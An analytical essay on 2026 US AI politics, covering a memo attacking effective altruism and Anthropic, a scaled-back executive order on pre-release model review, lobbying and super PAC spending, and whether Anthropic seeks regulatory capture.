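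The following week, a memo about the movement began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it, so the common label "White House memo" overstates its official standing. The adviser writes that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the network, and calls their family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also writes that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

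The administration had already been quarreling with Anthropic for more than a year. In May 2025 the company was lobbying Congress against a White House-backed bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that officials also complained that Anthropic had hired people from the Biden administration. Those hires included Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser who had worked at CSET. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans.

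### What the memo says about people and money

Several of the memo's factual claims are true or nearly true. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Effective altruists paid for much of the early research on catastrophic AI risk and for many of the fellowships that train people to work on it.

The claim that Dario Amodei helped build the movement is harder to judge. MacAskill, Ord, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld founded its best-known early organisations. Amodei was not among those founders, but AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days.

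Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for Anthropic's models, said effective altruism was not a theme of the company. These denials are about what people call themselves and don't contradict Time magazine's finding, which Scribner cites, that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Anthropic has an obvious reason to play down those ties now, but people also leave movements, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

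The phrase "built the AI-doom pipeline" goes too far. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence before effective altruism had a name. The phrase also implies that people worry about AI because they were recruited. Recruitment partly explains the concern among safety researchers, but it is a poor explanation for the concern among the president's own aides, some of whom became alarmed in 2026 after seeing what new models could do.

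### What it says about values

The phrase "shrimp over families" confuses how much someone values a shrimp with where they send a donation, so a grant database can't settle whether it is true of effective altruists. A donor can love their children far more than any shrimp and still give $100 to improve conditions on shrimp farms, because they think it will spare a huge number of animals some pain. Likewise, under Singer's argument that distance doesn't matter, a stranger abroad counts as much as a stranger at home, and most of the money goes abroad because it saves more lives there.

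The caricature of effective altruism has a real disagreement behind it. Someone who thinks a government or a citizen owes more to fellow Americans will reject Singer's argument, and "America First" is a version of that view. Trump's supporters also dislike the politics of the movement's members. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of respondents leaned left, and the group was mostly white and male, with an average age of 32.

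But these values have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. A person could reject all of them and still worry that hackers will use AI to attack American banks. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly tying any of them to Amodei. That list works against Amodei by association, and it would be just as effective if his warnings were correct.

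### How the movement replied

Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that the movement could explain itself better. His organisation supports the movement but does not direct it. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, said it was good that the movement has no leader, even if this means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

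The lack of a leader makes a centrally directed conspiracy less plausible. But it answers the complaint about influence less well, because Coefficient Giving can shape the field through its grants without leading it.

Robinson also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health has received much more money for many years. The funding comparison is right about the past but is becoming out of date, because AI safety takes a fast-growing share of Coefficient's giving.

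Polls contradict the memo's portrayal of the belief as fringe. In November 2025 Pew found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Two months earlier, Gallup had found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a 2026 Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

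Politicians of both parties have responded. The FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. The movement may still have influenced public opinion. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who was at one of its conferences, told AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today. But most Americans hold this belief, so it isn't fringe, whoever argued for it first.

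People outside the administration also dislike the movement. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety are "bullshit". The donor's investment is a reason to treat these remarks with caution, but Gebru, who has no such stake, had criticised the movement from the left four years earlier.

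### The order that Trump would not sign

In spring 2026, White House officials spent months negotiating an executive order on the government's access to new AI models. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, which was very good at finding security flaws in software, and a senior official called it a "red flashing light". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about attacks on the banking system. The draft asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for 90 days before release. Trump had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but called it off that morning.

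The best account is *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. It says that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that Sacks had changed Trump's mind in a last-minute call. Bessent and Wiles had not expected this and were unhappy about it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), drawing on Semafor's reporting, says that Musk and Zuckerberg also phoned Trump that night or the next morning. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies in the race with China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

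At the urging of Wiles and Bessent, Trump signed a slimmer order on 2 June that cut the review from 90 days to "up to" 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes Sacks calling this "a game changer", because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Industry executives had wanted about two weeks, so the cut took the order almost four-fifths of the way to their position.

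Some press accounts also credit Sacks with making the review voluntary and ruling out mandatory licensing. Lennett points out that the May draft already included both provisions. Sacks may have won them earlier, but they did not change between May and June.

This is much better evidence of an effect than any about effective altruism's network, because it includes two versions of a text, named people who asked for a change, and a decision that followed within hours. But most of the sources are anonymous, and officials who lost an argument have a reason to blame Sacks. Trump might also have disliked the draft anyway, as he said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

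Everyone knew the ceremony was the next day, so anyone who wanted to stop the order had to phone at about the same time. It would therefore also be a mistake to treat three calls in one night as proof of a joint plan. The Stanford Review's argument from timing has the same flaw.

OpenAI had supported the original draft. After the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI called the new order an important step, and Google welcomed it, according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. The dispute therefore divided the AI industry, as some of the largest developers were willing to accept more oversight than Musk and Zuckerberg were.

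### The regulator that stalled

That summer, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more ambitious plan, an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump separately that they did not. Trump declined to set it up, which frustrated some of his officials.

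| Measure | Wanted it, or wanted it stronger | Wanted it weaker or stopped | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of new models (May–June) | Bessent, Wiles, national security officials, OpenAI | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg | A voluntary review of up to 30 days instead of 90 |
| Industry-funded regulator (summer) | Hassabis, many other executives, some White House officials | Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk | Trump did not agree to it |

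Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang worried about who would sit on the body, and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three had commercial reasons to oppose the body, but their objection is serious. Ngo had predicted in 2024 that people would respond to licensing proposals by asking who would be on the board.

The Journal's account describes no effective altruist organisation winning anything. The one safety advocate it quotes, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, comments as an outsider. Such groups may have had influence that reporters missed, and the White House did hold regular calls with Anthropic executives. But even if the movement had hidden power over AI policy, it was losing to people who could phone the president.

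The opponents of regulation did not always win. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that in June the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. Anthropic had lobbied against the ban, but its lobbying was probably not decisive given that margin.

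At the White House on 29 September, the heads of the main AI companies promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

### Sacks's investments

Sacks joined the administration as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep working at his venture firm. Ethics officials made the firm sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. According to the Journal, its multibillion-dollar portfolio includes many AI start-ups and a stake in Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Sacks left his post as AI adviser in March 2026 and became co-chair of a White House technology council, so he held no full-time government job when he argued against the May draft. Some administration officials privately researched his businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

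The White House did not address his investments in its reply to the Journal. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the administration was committed to American innovation, the safe deployment of advanced AI, and national security.

The memo treats Amodei's family ties as suspicious, and by that standard Sacks's direct financial stake in the outcome should count for more. His holdings do not show that he gave Trump advice he didn't believe, since someone who expects AI to do a lot of good will naturally both invest in AI companies and oppose slowing them down. But the public can't check an adviser's sincerity, so the usual remedy is for the adviser to sell the holdings or stay out of the decision.

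### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic lobbies more than its reputation as an outsider suggests. It reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and $2.11 million from July to September, about $5.6 million in total. OpenAI's total for the same nine months was about $3.8 million. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter, but it uses a different accounting method, so its figure is not strictly comparable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

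Older companies still spend more on lobbying. Google regularly reports over $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft at least $2 million. Anthropic's highest quarter in 2025 was slightly above $1 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Anthropic in the third quarter included children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity.

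Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The filings don't support this, since Anthropic spent about 50% more than OpenAI and has lobbied for some rules and against others.

Elections involve much larger sums. Super PACs can spend without limit on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants a single, lighter set of federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. The filing figures below come from Citation Needed's two trackers, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The wider totals and the results come from a Bloomberg article on NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

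| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest disclosed sources | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); its staff, $3.2 million | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million |
| Spending for or against candidates, from filings | $23.3 million by late October | $37.3 million by late November |
| Total midterm spending, wider count | Over $63 million (its own figure) | At least $54 million |
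| Spending on Alex Bores | $13.2 million for | $8.2 million against |
| Favoured candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm with large AI investments, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Those two pairs of donors supplied nearly all of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future's main committee raised. The committee had collected $50.3 million of that by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS.

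Which side had more money depends on which donors are counted. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Meta announced $65 million for two groups of its own, which work on state elections and oppose state regulation of AI. Including Meta puts the opponents of stricter rules clearly ahead. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's total political giving at $116 million, mostly to Republicans, though much of it was for purposes other than AI policy.

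Some critics reject the division of AI donors into two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in combined donations from Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and their investors, and argues that all of this money drowns out ordinary voters, whatever rules the donors want.

Both networks also include a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, but the safety side has more to explain about its donors. Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave only $20 million of that, and the public doesn't know who gave most of the rest.

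Anthropic (2026) says its $40 million pays for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any election. The restriction is real, but the money can still support election spending indirectly. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that a nonprofit like Public First Action must not make electioneering its primary activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. On that reading, spending $40 million on education lets the group spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Transformer cautions that the limit may be much lower.

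### What the election money bought

The win rates in the table are weak evidence of influence. Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of the advertising also avoided the subject of AI. One early Leading the Future ad praised a Texas Republican as a Trump conservative and didn't directly mention AI.

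The clearest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, although Public First spent about 60% more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Nobody knows how he would have done without outside money, so researchers can't tell how much the spending affected the result.

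His defeat may have hurt the winners more than it helped them. After an outcry among OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Public First Action reported raising $20 million in the last ten days of June, which it attributed to the backlash.

Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertising in support of Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. In South Carolina, its network spent millions on a Republican senator who lost a seat her party had expected to keep. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A politician seeking re-election may care more about those voters than about an advertising budget.

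The money could still matter after the election. A federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so blocking one takes far fewer supporters than passing one. Leading the Future can therefore get much of what it wants even if most members of Congress disagree with it.

### Does Anthropic want regulatory capture?

Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation, and that it looked like a Trojan horse. Others say Anthropic in particular wants rules that would help its own business.

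Most of the rules under discussion apply only to the most advanced models, which only very rich companies can afford to train, so they are a poor fit for the usual theory that regulation hurts small firms more than large ones. Under that theory, if audits and paperwork cost any developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might gladly pay if it drove small rivals out of business.

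Anthropic could gain in less obvious ways:

- It already does a lot of safety testing, so a law that made everyone do the same would raise its rivals' costs more than its own.
- Under a voluntary review, the companies that cooperate lose time to those that don't. A company that intends to cooperate anyway is better off if the review is compulsory.
- Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and on "distillation", in which a rival trains its model on the answers of a better one. Both would hold back Chinese competitors. The export controls would cost Nvidia sales but cost Anthropic very little.
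- A single federal law that overrode state laws, as Anthropic's October draft partly would have, would reduce its legal costs.

Other parts of its programme would burden Anthropic itself. In July it called for independent evaluations, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. Such a law would affect Anthropic among the first, because it has some of the most capable models. It had already been through a forced suspension in June. Its opposition in 2025 to the ban on state laws also angered the administration, which it needed as a customer.

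When a rule serves both a company's finances and its principles, the company's support for it doesn't show which was the motive. Chip controls, for example, would also appeal to someone who sincerely fears that China will build dangerous AI. Amodei was publishing on AI safety in 2016, five years before he had a company to protect, so he did not invent the concern for business reasons. But he could be sincere and still prefer the version of a rule that costs his company least.

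It is more useful to compare what Anthropic asks for with what safety advocates who own no shares in it want. If conviction alone explained Anthropic's positions, the two should mostly agree. They agreed about the ban on state laws but disagreed about the October draft, whose rules on evaluators and on blocking models were weaker than many of those advocates wanted. Strong rules in those areas would have burdened Anthropic most, so the weaker ones look like self-interest, although fear of a hostile administration explains part of the difference. Amodei's November plan moved back towards the advocates, and the next bill Anthropic circulates will show whether the company is prepared to accept that burden.

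Regulatory capture also requires a result. Anthropic may have wanted capture, but it had not obtained a federal law of any kind by the end of November 2026. The executives who phoned Trump in May did change a rule in their own favour, but it is hard to say whether that left the public worse off. The worst incident of the summer, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a longer review before release would not necessarily have prevented it.
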